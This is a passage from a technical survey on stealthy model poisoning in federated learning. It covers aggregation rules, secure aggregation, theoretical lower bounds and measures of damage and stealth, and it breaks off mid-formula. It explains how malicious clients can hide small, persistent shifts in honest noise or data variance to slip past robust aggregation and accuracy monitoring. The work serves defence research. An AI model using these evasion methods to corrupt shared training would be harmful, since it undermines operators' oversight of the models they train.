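# Gradual accuracy loss as a sign of stealthy model poisoning in federated learning

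## Federated training and what the server can see

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with many separate owners, called clients, such as phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the resulting change in the model's parameters to a central server, which combines these changes into a shared global model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) proposed the method at Google, in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, for data such as typed messages and photos, which people may not want to upload. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020) report in *FLTrust* that Google has since used it for next-word prediction on its Android keyboard, and that the Chinese bank WeBank has used it to predict credit risk.

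The arrangement also lets a dishonest client send the server a deliberately altered update, an attack researchers call model poisoning. If the client alters its updates only slightly but over many rounds, the global model may become less accurate without any single update looking wrong. Whether the attack works, and whether the system's operators would notice, depends a good deal on what the server can observe.

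### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. In the scheme of McMahan and colleagues, federated averaging (often "FedAvg"), a round goes like this:

1. The server picks a random subset of the clients and sends them the current global model.
2. Each chosen client trains the model on its own data, nudging the parameters in whatever direction reduces the error on its examples.
3. Each client returns its update, meaning its new parameters minus the ones it received, along with the number of examples it trained on.
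4. The server averages the updates, giving more weight to clients with more examples, and adds the average to the global model.

As a formula:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_i \frac{n_i}{n}\, g_i$$

Here $w_t$ is the list of the global model's parameters in round $t$, $g_i$ is the update from client $i$, $n_i$ is that client's number of examples, and $n$ is the total over all clients in the round. (McMahan and colleagues average whole models instead of updates, which comes to the same thing.)

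Ten clients with 100 examples each send updates for a single parameter. Nine are honest and send 0.08, 0.09, 0.09, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.11, 0.11 and 0.12. If the tenth is also honest and sends 0.10, the average is 0.10. If it sends −5.9, the average is −0.50, and the parameter moves five times as far, in the wrong direction. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi et al., 2017) proves more generally that under any rule that adds up the updates with fixed non-zero weights, one bad client that knows the other updates can force any result.

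The server can easily spot an update of −5.9. Suppose the tenth client instead sends 0.08, the same value as one of the honest clients. The average is then 0.098, so the parameter moves 2% less than it should have, and the server can't tell from the value alone that the client is malicious. Whether such shortfalls add up over many rounds is a theoretical question.

### What reaches the server and what stays hidden

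In plain federated averaging, the server receives each client's update separately, along with a claimed data size that it cannot verify. *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) points out that clients can exaggerate what they have to offer. Under federated averaging, an inflated data size directly increases a client's influence. If the tenth client above claims 900 examples instead of 100, its weight rises from a tenth to a half.

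The server cannot see the clients' data or observe their training. *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2018) describes this as a design choice made for privacy. As a result, the server cannot run the most obvious test of a suspicious update, which is to repeat the client's training and check whether it produces the same update.

The server may also rarely receive updates from the same client. Lyu, Yu and Yang (2020), in *Threats to Federated Learning*, distinguish between federations of businesses and federations of consumer devices. A business federation has a handful of members that take part frequently, while a device federation may have millions of clients, and the server seldom picks the same one twice. McMahan and colleagues noted that the server can average updates without knowing who sent them, so clients could send them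 through an anonymising network. The server could not then build a record of any client's behaviour.

Secure aggregation also hides the individual updates. The server needs only two totals, the weighted sum of the updates and the sum of the data sizes. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, designed a protocol that reveals only such totals. Each pair of clients agrees on a random mask, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. If client A's value is 0.10, client B's is 0.08 and their mask is 37, the server receives 37.10 and −36.92. Neither number is informative alone, but they add up to 0.18. The real protocol uses whole numbers that wrap round at a fixed limit, so that a masked value looks random, and it has extra steps for phones that drop out partway through.

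Secure aggregation protects clients from a curious server but does not protect the server from a dishonest client, and its security analysis assumes that all clients follow the protocol. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019), which describes Google's production system, presents secure aggregation as an optional step whose overhead limits each group to some hundreds of users. With several groups in a round, the server would still see one sum per group, but a single bad update would be a small part of a sum over many clients. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, a survey by Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues (2026), lists inspection of local updates by the server as possible only without secure aggregation.

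One possible way round this is for a client to attach a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic guarantee that its hidden update satisfies some condition, such as lying within a permitted range. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) treats doing this efficiently as an open problem. A range proof would also stop only the −5.9 in the example and let the 0.08 through.

### Untargeted attacks and backdoors

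An untargeted poisoning attack is meant to lower the model's overall accuracy. A backdoor attack instead adds a hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker has chosen, such as images with a particular logo in the corner, while accuracy on other inputs stays normal. This report is about untargeted attacks and covers backdoors only where research on them is relevant to the same defences.

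A backdoor leaves performance on clean inputs intact, which is why Lyu and colleagues consider it harder to detect. An untargeted attack is meant to reduce accuracy, so it can't avoid affecting that performance. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls untargeted attacks "availability" attacks and judges that operators can usually detect them by monitoring ordinary performance metrics, since they cause a large degradation. It adds that in federated learning they usually require control of a large percentage of the clients. The judgement about detection depends on the degradation being large, and a slow attack tries to do damage without causing a drop large enough for such monitoring to detect.

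### Checks on updates

The server can look for a bad client by comparing updates with one another, or with a reference of its own. The simplest measure is Euclidean distance, the ordinary straight-line distance extended to as many dimensions as the model has parameters:

$$\lVert g_i - g_j \rVert = \sqrt{\sum_p (g_{i,p} - g_{j,p})^2}$$

where $p$ runs over the parameters. Bhagoji and colleagues propose a check that takes the distances from one client's update to all the others and flags the client if their range differs too much from the range among the rest.

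Cosine similarity ignores length and compares direction:

$$\cos(g_i, g_0) = \frac{g_i \cdot g_0}{\lVert g_i \rVert\, \lVert g_0 \rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two updates is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. In FLTrust, the defence of Cao and colleagues, the reference $g_0$ is an update that the server computes by training on a small clean dataset, of fewer than 100 examples in some tests. The server rescales every client's update to the length of $g_0$ and weights it by its cosine similarity to $g_0$, counting negative values as zero. A client therefore gains nothing by sending a very long update, and an update that points against $g_0$ has no effect.

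Robust aggregation takes another route. Instead of accusing anyone, the server replaces the average with a rule that outliers cannot drag far. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed two such rules, both of which treat each parameter separately. The median takes the middle value of that parameter across the $m$ clients in the round:

$$g_p = \operatorname{med}\{g_{1,p}, \ldots, g_{m,p}\}$$

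The trimmed mean sorts the values, drops the $b$ largest and the $b$ smallest, and averages what remains:

$$g_p = \frac{1}{m-2b} \sum_{i=b+1}^{m-b} g_{(i),p}$$

where $g_{(i),p}$ is the $i$-th smallest value.

Krum, the rule of Blanchard and colleagues, keeps a single client's whole update and discards the rest. Its designers first considered choosing the update closest to all the others, and saw that colluding clients could defeat this: some send extreme updates that shift the centre of the whole set, and another sits on the new centre and wins. Krum therefore counts only near neighbours. If at most $f$ clients are bad, each update gets the score

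$$s_i = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert g_i - g_j \rVert^2$$

where $N_i$ holds the $m - f - 2$ updates nearest to $g_i$. The server adopts the update with the lowest score, in other words the one in the tightest crowd.

All three rules limit the effect of the −5.9. The median and Krum both give 0.10, and the trimmed mean with $b = 1$ gives 0.0975. The trimmed mean discards −5.9 and 0.12, but keeps the honest 0.08 that it would otherwise have discarded. This limits the damage without removing it. If the bad client sends 0.08 instead, the result is again 0.0975, so a less conspicuous update does just as much damage.

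Yin and colleagues warned that bad messages with moderate values are hard to detect, and that even a few can cause a significant loss of performance. Crude attacks, such as reversing an honest update or replacing it with random values, produce updates far from the honest ones, and Li and colleagues note that robust rules can identify and discard them. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark of backdoor attacks, found that the trimmed mean and the median could not effectively stop attackers who poison repeatedly. This result may not apply to untargeted attacks, but it suggests that withstanding a single round of poisoning is weak evidence that a rule is robust.

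### Checks on results

The server can also ignore the updates' shape and ask how well the model works. For this it needs held-out data, meaning labelled examples that played no part in training. Accuracy is the share of them that the model gets right:

$$A(w) = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{(x,y) \in T} \mathbf{1}[f(x; w) = y]$$

where $T$ is the held-out set, $f(x; w)$ is the model's answer to input $x$, and the bracket counts 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

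The server can use this number in two ways. Bhagoji and colleagues apply it to single updates. The server adds one client's update to the current model, measures the accuracy, and compares it with the accuracy it gets from the other clients' updates. If the client's version is worse by more than a threshold, the server flags it. A high threshold lets bad updates through, while a very low one flags honest clients with unusual data. Bhagoji and colleagues point out that standard federated learning includes neither this check nor the one on distances.

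The server can also track the accuracy of the global model from round to round. This works under secure aggregation because it needs no individual updates, but it does not reveal which client is responsible for a drop. The server also needs test data that resemble users' data, and accuracy measured on a small held-out set is noisy.

### Why honest updates differ

The example so far made the server's job easier by having honest clients nearly agree, which real clients often don't. Data are IID, or "independent and identically distributed", when every client's examples are in effect random draws from one common pool. They are non-IID when they differ systematically from client to client, as they do on phones, because people type and photograph different things. McMahan and colleagues treated non-IID data as a defining property of federated learning, where a client's own error can be an arbitrarily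 bad guide to the error over everyone's data. Honest clients with different data train towards different local goals, so they send different updates.

Non-IID data makes poisoning harder for the server to detect, because nearly all its checks look for updates that differ from the rest. Wang, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Defense Strategies Toward Model Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, put non-IID data first among the reasons poisoning is hard to detect. The proof behind Krum assumes that honest updates all come from the same distribution. Bhagoji and colleagues deliberately gave their clients IID data to make the attacker's task harder, since bad updates are then easier to distinguish.

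Suppose the nine honest clients send −0.05, 0.00, 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.25. Their average is still 0.10, and if a tenth honest client sends 0.10, every rule still returns 0.10. A malicious tenth client can now send −0.05, again copying an honest client's value.

| Rule | Honest clients agree, bad update −5.9 | Honest clients agree, bad update 0.08 | Honest clients differ, bad update −0.05 |
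|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | −0.50 | 0.098 | 0.085 |
| Median | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.075 |
| Trimmed mean ($b = 1$) | 0.0975 | 0.0975 | 0.081 |
| Krum ($f = 1$) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The same trick now sets the plain average back by 15% instead of 2%, and the robust rules do even worse. With Krum, the parameter makes half the progress it should. These are made-up numbers for one parameter, and other numbers would rank the rules differently. But in general, the more the honest clients' updates differ from one another, the further a bad update can stray while still looking like one of them.

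### Two kinds of stealth

"Stealthy" can therefore mean two things, which papers on poisoning often conflate. Update stealth is how hard it is to tell a poisoned update from honest ones, which depends on the check used and how much the honest updates vary. Outcome stealth is the degree to which the loss of accuracy goes unnoticed or is attributed to ordinary causes.

An attack can hide its individual updates without hiding its effect on the global model, and the reverse is also possible. A group of clients might send updates that pass every distance check and still ruin the model within twenty rounds. The operator would see that something was wrong but not know which clients were responsible. Conversely, a client that always sends an update of zero is easy to spot for anyone who inspects the updates, but it only slows training a little, and slow training has many innocent explanations. Even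 an accuracy check can be limited to testing whether individual updates look normal. Bhagoji and colleagues apply such a check to single updates, and passing it is little indication of how suspicious an operator would find the global model's accuracy over a hundred rounds.

Many ordinary causes might plausibly change a model's accuracy. McMahan and colleagues mention client datasets that change over time, clients that send corrupted updates, and phones whose availability depends on who owns them. For example, speakers of American and British English tend to plug in their phones at different hours. An operator also has no unpoisoned copy of the same training run for comparison. If poisoning only slows the rise in accuracy, there may be no visible fall.

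Gradual poisoning can make accuracy drift down, or fail to rise, in a way that a patient observer might notice, but the slow pace also makes the change easy to miss. Suppose an alarm goes off whenever accuracy drops by a full percentage point between one round and the next, and an attack lowers accuracy by a tenth of a point per round. After a hundred rounds the model has lost ten points without setting off the alarm, although anyone who compared round 100 with round 0 would see the loss at once.

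## Theory: why small errors in each round add up

One update that falls slightly short does almost no harm, so a slow attack works only if the shortfalls accumulate faster than later training corrects them. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that a large class of defences cannot rule this out, even when all clients have IID data. ("Byzantine" is the field's term for participants who may send anything at all, whether from malice or malfunction.)

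Karimireddy and colleagues wanted to explain why published attacks such as "A Little Is Enough" had got past the median and Krum. Honest updates are noisy because each client trains on a random sample of examples, and they argue that a malicious client can hide a small change in that noise. Over many rounds, the noise pushes the model in every direction and mostly cancels out, but the hidden change adds up because it always pushes the same way. They call such attacks time-coupled.

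### Drift in one dimension

The effect is easiest to see with a single parameter, $x$. Training tries to minimise the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model is. Suppose the loss is

$$f(x) = \frac{\mu x^2}{2}$$

which is a bowl with its lowest point at $x = 0$. The constant $\mu$, here 0.1, sets how steeply the sides rise. In each round every client reports the gradient, meaning the slope of the loss at the current $x$. The server averages the reports and moves $x$ downhill by $\eta = 0.1$ times the average. The true slope is $\mu x$, but each report also contains a random error with a standard deviation of $\sigma = 1$.

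There are 100 clients, and after $x$ has reached 0, ten of them start subtracting 1 from every slope they measure. Each of their reports looks ordinary because, if the noise follows a bell curve, about one honest report in six is off by at least 1 in the same direction. Together the ten clients lower the average by 0.1. The noise in an average of 100 reports has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{100}$, which is also 0.1, so the server can't tell the attack from noise using a single round.

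Now let the rounds continue. Write $\delta$ for the malicious share of clients, here 0.1. Leaving the noise aside, each round gives

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta(\mu x_t - \delta\sigma)$$

and after $t$ rounds the excess loss, meaning the loss above its minimum, is

$$f(x_t) = \frac{(\delta\sigma)^2}{2\mu}\left(1 - (1 - \eta\mu)^t\right)^2 = 0.05\,(1 - 0.99^t)^2$$

| Round | Distance $x$ has drifted | Typical distance from noise alone | Excess loss from the shift |
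|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.000005 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.0005 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.020 |
| 300 | 0.95 | 0.07 | 0.045 |
| Limit | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.050 |

The decline is gradual at first because the loss curve is nearly flat around its minimum, so a small drift raises the loss very little. The loss rises fastest around round 70, but only by about 0.00025 per round. It then levels off because the honest clients' updates push $x$ back more strongly the further it moves from 0. At $x = 1$ the true slope is 0.1, which exactly cancels the shift.

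In any single round the shift and the noise are the same size, but in the long run the shift raises the loss by 0.05 and the noise by about 0.00025, a ratio of 200 to 1. Adding clients would reduce the noise further but would not change the shift, provided the malicious share stays at 10%. A flatter bowl leads to a higher final loss, but more slowly. With $\mu = 0.01$ the loss approaches 0.5 instead of 0.05, and $x$ takes about ten times as long to settle.

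This server uses plain averaging, but the median would hardly do better, because it protects against extreme values and the malicious updates aren't extreme. With Gaussian noise and many clients, the same ten per cent move the median by about 0.089, compared with 0.1 for the mean, and the excess loss settles at about 0.04.

### Methods that ignore who sent what

The server could expose the ten clients by averaging each client's reports over time. After 100 rounds, the noise in one client's average has a standard deviation of only 0.1, while the shift is still 1. However, this requires the server to link reports from the same client across rounds.

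Karimireddy and colleagues describe the difference in terms of permutation invariance. A method is permutation-invariant if its output stays the same when someone shuffles the clients' names anew in every round. Every memoryless rule, meaning one that uses only the current round's updates, has this property, because the names are arbitrary labels within a single round. The average, the median, the trimmed mean and Krum all give the same result whatever order the updates arrive in.

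Some methods with a memory are also permutation-invariant. A server that stores every update it receives still can't track any one client if it discards the record of who sent each update. Secure aggregation or an anonymising network prevents the server from linking updates to clients, so the clients would have to store the memory themselves.

### The lower bound

Theorem II of the 2021 paper concerns any permutation-invariant method. It states that for some training problem, the method's output $\tilde{x}_t$ after $t$ rounds has an expected excess loss of at least

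$$\mathbb{E}[f(\tilde{x}_t)] - f(x^\star) \geq \Omega\left(\frac{\delta\sigma^2}{\mu}\right)$$

where:

- $x^\star$ is the true minimum and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over the randomness in training
- $\delta$ is the largest share of clients that may be malicious
- $\sigma^2$ is the largest variance an honest client's gradient may have
- $\mu$ is the least curvature of the loss
- $\Omega$ means "at least some fixed multiple of".

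The number of rounds does not appear in the bound, so training for longer doesn't help.

The theorem assumes that the same clients are malicious in every round. This makes the result stronger, because the server could in principle learn who they are. The theorem also assumes that the problem is strongly convex, meaning that the loss has curvature of at least $\mu$ everywhere. Finally, it requires $\delta n$ to be at least $4(1 + \log t)$, where $n$ is the total number of clients and the logarithm is natural. With 10% malicious clients, 100 rounds need at least 225 clients. The 100 clients in the example satisfy this condition for only four rounds, so the drift there comes from the example's own arithmetic and not from the theorem.

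For the proof, Karimireddy and colleagues construct two scenarios that look identical to a server without names.

In the honest scenario, the noise is lopsided. Most reports equal $\mu x$, but with probability $\delta/6$, a report is lower by $\sigma/\sqrt{\delta/6}$. For $\sigma = 1$ and $\delta = 0.1$, one report in 60 is lower by 7.7. Because these rare reports are genuine, they move the true minimum from $x = 0$ to $x = 0.13/\mu$.

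In the attacked scenario, every honest client reports exactly $\mu x$, and the true minimum is at 0. The malicious clients send the same rare low values, in the same numbers, as chance produces in the honest scenario. They can do this as long as the number of low values needed never exceeds the number of malicious clients. The condition on $n$ ensures that this holds for the whole run with probability at least one half.

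When it holds, the server receives the same collection of values in both scenarios and so must give the same answer. The minima lie $\sigma\sqrt{\delta/6}/\mu$ apart, so the answer is wrong in at least one scenario, by an amount of order $\delta\sigma^2/\mu$.

The malicious values in this proof are large, more than seven standard deviations from the mean, and they escape detection only because honest clients sometimes send such values too. This is why the bound grows in proportion to $\delta$, while the excess loss from the one-$\sigma$ shift grows with $\delta^2$. The proof therefore supports the general claim that an attack can hide in noise, but it doesn't model an attack made of tiny changes.

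It also does not imply that every memoryless rule suffers lasting damage under attack. A server using the median would settle at $x = 0$ in both scenarios, so the attack would not affect it. With only honest clients, however, it would miss the true minimum, because the median ignores rare large values. Plain averaging finds the true minimum in the honest scenario but not in the attacked one. Karimireddy and colleagues give other cases in which robust rules fail with no attacker present. In one, the noise is skewed, with a mean of 1.5 and a median of about 1.26, and this gap remains however many clients take part.

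### Lasting error without a visible fall

Theorem II shows that, on some worst-case problem, training cannot get below a minimum error. This is milder than the "divergence" that the paper's introduction attributes to time-coupled attacks, a word that suggests a model that gets worse without limit. The theorem does not describe how the model reaches that error, which matters for outcome stealth.

In the example, the loss rises because training had already finished. If training instead starts at $x = 5$ with the ten malicious clients present from the beginning, the loss never rises. It falls from 1.25 to 0.30 after 100 rounds and 0.07 after 300, then flattens out at 0.05. A run with only honest clients would have reached 0.003 after 300 rounds, but the operator sees only a model that improved and then stopped improving.

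If training starts at $x = -5$, the attack helps for a while because the shift happens to point towards the minimum. After 100 rounds the loss is 0.07, compared with 0.17 without the attack. The loss under attack starts to rise only after about round 180. So the same hidden shift can produce a decline, a plateau or a temporary improvement, depending on where the model starts.

Excess loss also doesn't determine how far accuracy falls. A small excess may change none of the model's answers, or it may make many borderline ones wrong. And neural networks don't have bowl-shaped losses. A lower bound on simple problems shows that no general guarantee is possible, but it gives little indication of how much accuracy a particular network would lose.

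These results also measure error against the clients' own objective, whereas users care about new data. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) examines how malicious clients affect the gap between the two by analysing stability, meaning how little the trained model changes when one training example changes. It finds that clients who send arbitrary updates can reduce stability more than clients who only train on poisoned data. For one robust rule, when at least a third of clients are malicious, the loss of stability is at least of order $\sqrt{f/(n-2f)}$, where $f$ of the $n$ clients are malicious. A model could therefore do worse on new examples than its training loss suggests, though a slow attack would normally assume a far smaller share of malicious clients.

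### When the malicious clients change

Theorem II need not apply to a server that tracks client identities, because in the attacked scenario the low values always come from the same clients. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that this exception disappears if a different set of clients may be malicious in every round. The low values then come from different clients in different rounds, as they do in the honest scenario, so identities no longer help the server tell the two scenarios apart. In that case the lower bound applies to every method, and none can converge to the true minimum.

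They suggest registering all participants in advance, which stops an attacker from inventing new identities. A registered client can still behave well in some rounds and badly in others. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (Dorfman, Yehya and Levy, 2024) adds that membership in federated learning naturally changes as clients join and leave. In a large federation of phones, there may be little history to use even if the same phones are always malicious.

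Dorfman and colleagues studied cases between a fixed set of malicious clients and one that changes every round. For IID data and bounded noise, they designed a method that tolerates changes in roughly $\sqrt{T}$ of $T$ rounds without converging more slowly. Ignoring constants, that is about 100 rounds in a run of 10,000. Beyond that, the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds with changes.

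Long memory can even become a weakness. If the server or the clients average over many past rounds, a client's old misbehaviour still affects the result after the client has turned honest. Dorfman and colleagues describe an attack on momentum, a common way of averaging past gradients, that only needs the set of misbehaving clients to change in about $\sqrt{T}$ of the $T$ training rounds.

A more direct remedy is for each client to use more examples per round, which reduces the noise that can hide a malicious update. By their analysis, this would take on the order of $T$ examples per round, or $T^2$ over all $T$ rounds. For 1,000 rounds, that is about a million gradient computations per client, again ignoring constants.

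### Non-IID data

So far we have assumed that honest clients disagree only because of random noise, which fades as the server averages over time. With non-IID data, they also disagree because their data differ, and averaging over time doesn't remove that disagreement. A client whose reports lean the same way for 100 rounds may therefore be malicious or just have unusual data.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, turned this into a lower bound on the excess loss of order $\delta\zeta^2/\mu$, where $\zeta^2$ bounds the mean squared distance of honest clients' true gradients from their average. The formula looks like the one in Theorem II with $\zeta$ in place of $\sigma$, but it covers every method, including those that keep a record of each client. It holds even if the clients compute their gradients exactly and the same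 clients are malicious in every round.

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, worked out an explicit version. If $f$ of the $n$ clients are malicious, no method can guarantee an excess loss smaller than

$$\frac{\delta\,G^2}{8\mu\,\left(1 - 2\delta - \delta B^2\right)}$$

where $\delta = f/n$ is again the malicious share, $G$ measures how much honest clients disagree at the best overall model, and $B$ measures how much their disagreement grows away from it. Take 100 clients, ten of them malicious, with $\mu = 0.1$ and $G = 1$. The bound is 0.16 if $B = 0$ and 1.25 if $B^2 = 7$. At $B^2 = 8$ there is no guarantee at all, because the malicious share has reached the breakdown point of $1/(2 + B^2)$. Before this result, researchers had put the breakdown point at one half.

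The proof again compares two scenarios that the server can't tell apart. A group of clients with unusual data is honest in one and malicious in the other but behaves identically in both, so perfect update stealth is possible in principle.

Work since 2025 has separated the effects of noise and non-IID data more sharply. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (Shi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) divides the error into a part that vanishes with enough training and a part that remains. With suitable techniques, noise affects only the vanishing part, so it slows training but doesn't increase the final error. The remaining part comes from non-IID data and also depends on the aggregation rule.

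Shi and colleagues compare aggregation rules using a coefficient. The squared distance between a rule's output and the honest average is at most this coefficient times the variance among honest updates. With 10% malicious clients, no rule can have a coefficient below 0.125. Their formulas give about 0.84 for the trimmed mean, 5.1 for the median and 6.75 for Krum. These are worst-case guarantees, and the rules may do much better on ordinary data.

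Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, proved that the permanent error is unavoidable for robust rules as a class, using an argument very close to the drift example. In a simplified version, two honest clients have gradients $\mu x + G$ and $\mu x - G$. The aggregation rule returns their average minus $\sqrt{\kappa}\,G$, where $\kappa$ is the rule's coefficient, so its error is as large as its guarantee allows. Repeating this error every round is equivalent to training on a different loss whose minimum is at $\sqrt{\kappa}\,G/\mu$. The model converges there, with an excess loss of $\kappa G^2/(2\mu)$. Momentum does not help, because averaging a constant error over time leaves it unchanged.

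Every client in that proof is honest, and the damage comes entirely from the rule. Ruan and colleagues saw the same effect when they trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits with 17 honest clients. When the clients had very different data, the robust rules did noticeably worse than plain averaging, with or without momentum. When the data were similar but the gradients were noisy, momentum removed most of the difference.

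A server that expects too many malicious clients makes this cost larger. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) considers rules that need an estimate $\hat{f}$ of how many clients are malicious, and assumes that the estimate is not too low. In the worst case the average squared gradient stays above

$$\frac{\hat{f}\,G^2}{n - f - \hat{f}}$$

With 100 clients, ten of them malicious, the bound is $0.125\,G^2$ if the server estimates the number of malicious clients correctly and $0.8\,G^2$ if it guesses 40. With no malicious clients and a guess of ten, the bound is still $0.11\,G^2$. An operator who uses a robust rule on non-IID data should therefore expect some lasting loss of performance even without an attack, and could mistake the effect of a slow attack for this normal loss.

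Privacy protection can add another source of error. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) covers training with malicious clients, non-IID data and a guarantee that the trained model reveals little about any one client. Its lower bound on the error stays above zero even without malicious clients. This remaining error grows with the number of parameters and the disagreement between clients, and shrinks as more clients join.

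All these non-IID bounds assume that honest clients still disagree at the best overall model. Karimireddy and colleagues show in the 2020 paper that training can reach the true minimum if the model is large enough to fit every client's data at once and the malicious share is small enough. The honest gradients then all shrink to zero, and a client that keeps pushing in another direction stands out more and more. In that case, non-IID data would hide malicious clients best early in training, when accuracy is still rising and a shortfall would look like slow progress.

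## How damage and stealth are measured

The lower bounds measure damage as excess loss above the true minimum, which nobody knows for a real neural network. Experimenters instead train one model with malicious clients and another without them, keep everything else the same, and compare the models' accuracy. They also have to choose a test of stealth, and attacks that researchers call stealthy have passed quite different tests.

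### Measures of damage

The most direct measure is the accuracy lost in round $t$:

$$D_t = A_t^{\text{clean}} - A_t^{\text{attacked}}$$

*A Model Consistency-Based Countermeasure to GAN-Based Data Poisoning Attack in Federated Learning* (2024) applies this formula to VagueGAN, an attack in which malicious clients train on artificially generated images. On Fashion-MNIST, a standard set of small clothing images, accuracy was 87.97% without the attack and 85.87% when a fifth of the clients were malicious, a loss of 2.10 percentage points.

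A training run can have hundreds of rounds, so researchers usually summarize $D_t$ as a single number. The simplest choice is the loss in final accuracy. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) instead compares the best accuracy that each run reaches in any round. *AGRAMPLIFIER* (2023) averages accuracy over a monitoring period. The pace of the damage can also matter, and it can be measured as the slope of a straight line fitted to accuracy over rounds or as the number of rounds until the loss reaches a given size.

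These measures can give very different results. Suppose a model that isn't attacked reaches 90% accuracy in round 100 and stays there until round 200. Under attack A, the model reaches 90% in round 100 but then loses 0.05 percentage points per round. Under attack B, it levels off at 85% by round 100.

| Measure | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss in final accuracy | 5 points | 5 points |
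| Loss in best accuracy | 0 | 5 points |
| Mean loss, rounds 101–200 | 2.5 points | 5 points |
| Slope, rounds 101–200 | −0.05 points per round | 0 |
| Round by which the loss reaches 2 points | 140 | 100 or earlier |

Best accuracy reflects none of the damage from attack A. Leaving out that damage would be fair if the operator could restore a saved copy of the model from round 100, but the operator would first have to notice the decline. Attack B does more damage than attack A, yet its accuracy slope is zero.

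Final accuracy also depends on which clients the server happens to pick in the last few rounds. In the VagueGAN experiments, the server picked ten of 60 clients per round. When it picked more than two malicious ones, accuracy generally dipped and then recovered over the next few ordinary rounds. A run that stops during a dip therefore has a lower final accuracy than one that stops just before it.

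### The attack-free run

Most of these measures need an attack-free run for comparison that matches the attacked run in every other respect. Shejwalkar and colleagues list the accuracy of different aggregation rules without an attacker on non-IID data from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Plain averaging reached 86.6%, the median 84.2% and Krum 46.9%. If someone compared Krum under attack with plain averaging without an attack, they would attribute to the attack about 40 points of accuracy that Krum loses by itself.

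Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Federated Art Chase*, measure damage properly by comparing training with and without malicious clients. They took a model that already recognised sketches well, trained it further with ten clients for 50 rounds, and tested it on the same 5,000 images after every round. Without an attack, accuracy stayed between 97.60% and 97.74%. A backdoor planted by three of the ten clients lowered final accuracy by 0.30 percentage points, and one planted by five clients lowered it by 0.54. They call these losses "close to the resolution of a single run" and conclude that accuracy on clean images would not reveal the backdoor.

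In practice, a provider has no attack-free run to compare against. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of a model that could reach 85% accuracy but that an attack holds between 78% and 82%. The provider "will never know" that 85% was possible and will assume the lower accuracy is the best achievable. Training a second model on another random sample of clients wouldn't help much, because about the same share of them would be malicious.

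An operator therefore can't compute $D_t$, and a large value is no evidence that anyone would notice the attack.

### Early tests of update stealth

Bhagoji and colleagues gave an early definition of stealth that a server could test. In their targeted attack, one of ten clients was malicious and tried to make the model misclassify one chosen picture of a sandal as a sneaker. They judged the malicious client's updates by the accuracy and distance checks described earlier.

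The accuracy check allows the malicious client's model to be up to 10% less accurate than the model built from all the other clients' updates. The plain attack never passed. A version of the attack designed for stealth passed in 10 of 15 rounds, and a further refinement brought the malicious client's accuracy close to the global model's.

The distance check is more interesting. Let the distances among honest updates range from $l$ to $u$, and the distances from the suspect's update to the others range from $a$ to $b$. The server flags the suspect unless

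$$\max\{|b - l|,\ |a - u|\} < \kappa$$

where $\kappa$ is a threshold that the server sets. Suppose honest distances range from 4 to 6 and $\kappa = 3$. A client whose distances also range from 4 to 6 scores 2 and passes. A client at distances of 7 to 9 scores 5, so the server flags it. A client at distances of 1 to 3 also scores 5, even though it is closer to the honest updates than they are to one another.

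As training went on, the plain attack's updates moved closer to the honest ones, while the distances among honest clients stayed about the same. A server that only looked for distant updates would have been less and less likely to flag the attack. The refined attack's distances overlapped with the honest ones throughout training.

### Why an update can be too close

Closeness to the average counts against a client because honest updates tend to lie some distance from it. A model has many parameters, and every honest client brings its own noise to each of them.

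Suppose a model has 10,000 parameters, and honest updates differ from their average by independent random amounts with a standard deviation of 1 in each parameter. The squared differences add up to about 10,000, so an honest update lies at a distance of about 100 from the average. This distance has a standard deviation of only about 0.7, so hardly any honest update is near the average.

A one-sided test that flags distances above 102 would pass an update at a distance of 10, but a two-sided test that accepts only distances between 98 and 102 would flag it. Real updates vary more, particularly with non-IID data, so the accepted band would have to be wider.

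A two-sided test can still miss an attack. If an update contains ordinary noise and is shifted by 0.1 in every parameter, much as in the drift example, its distance is $\sqrt{100^2 + 10^2}$, or about 100.5, which is well within the band. But the test catches an attacker who sends the average plus a small shift, without the noise.

Many measures of stealth are nevertheless one-sided. The VagueGAN study first compresses each client's model to two numbers with principal component analysis, a method that keeps the directions in which the models vary most. It then finds the centre of the honest models, $u_t$, and the centre of the poisoned ones, $u_t^p$, and defines stealth as

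$$S_t = \frac{1}{\lVert u_t - u_t^p \rVert}$$

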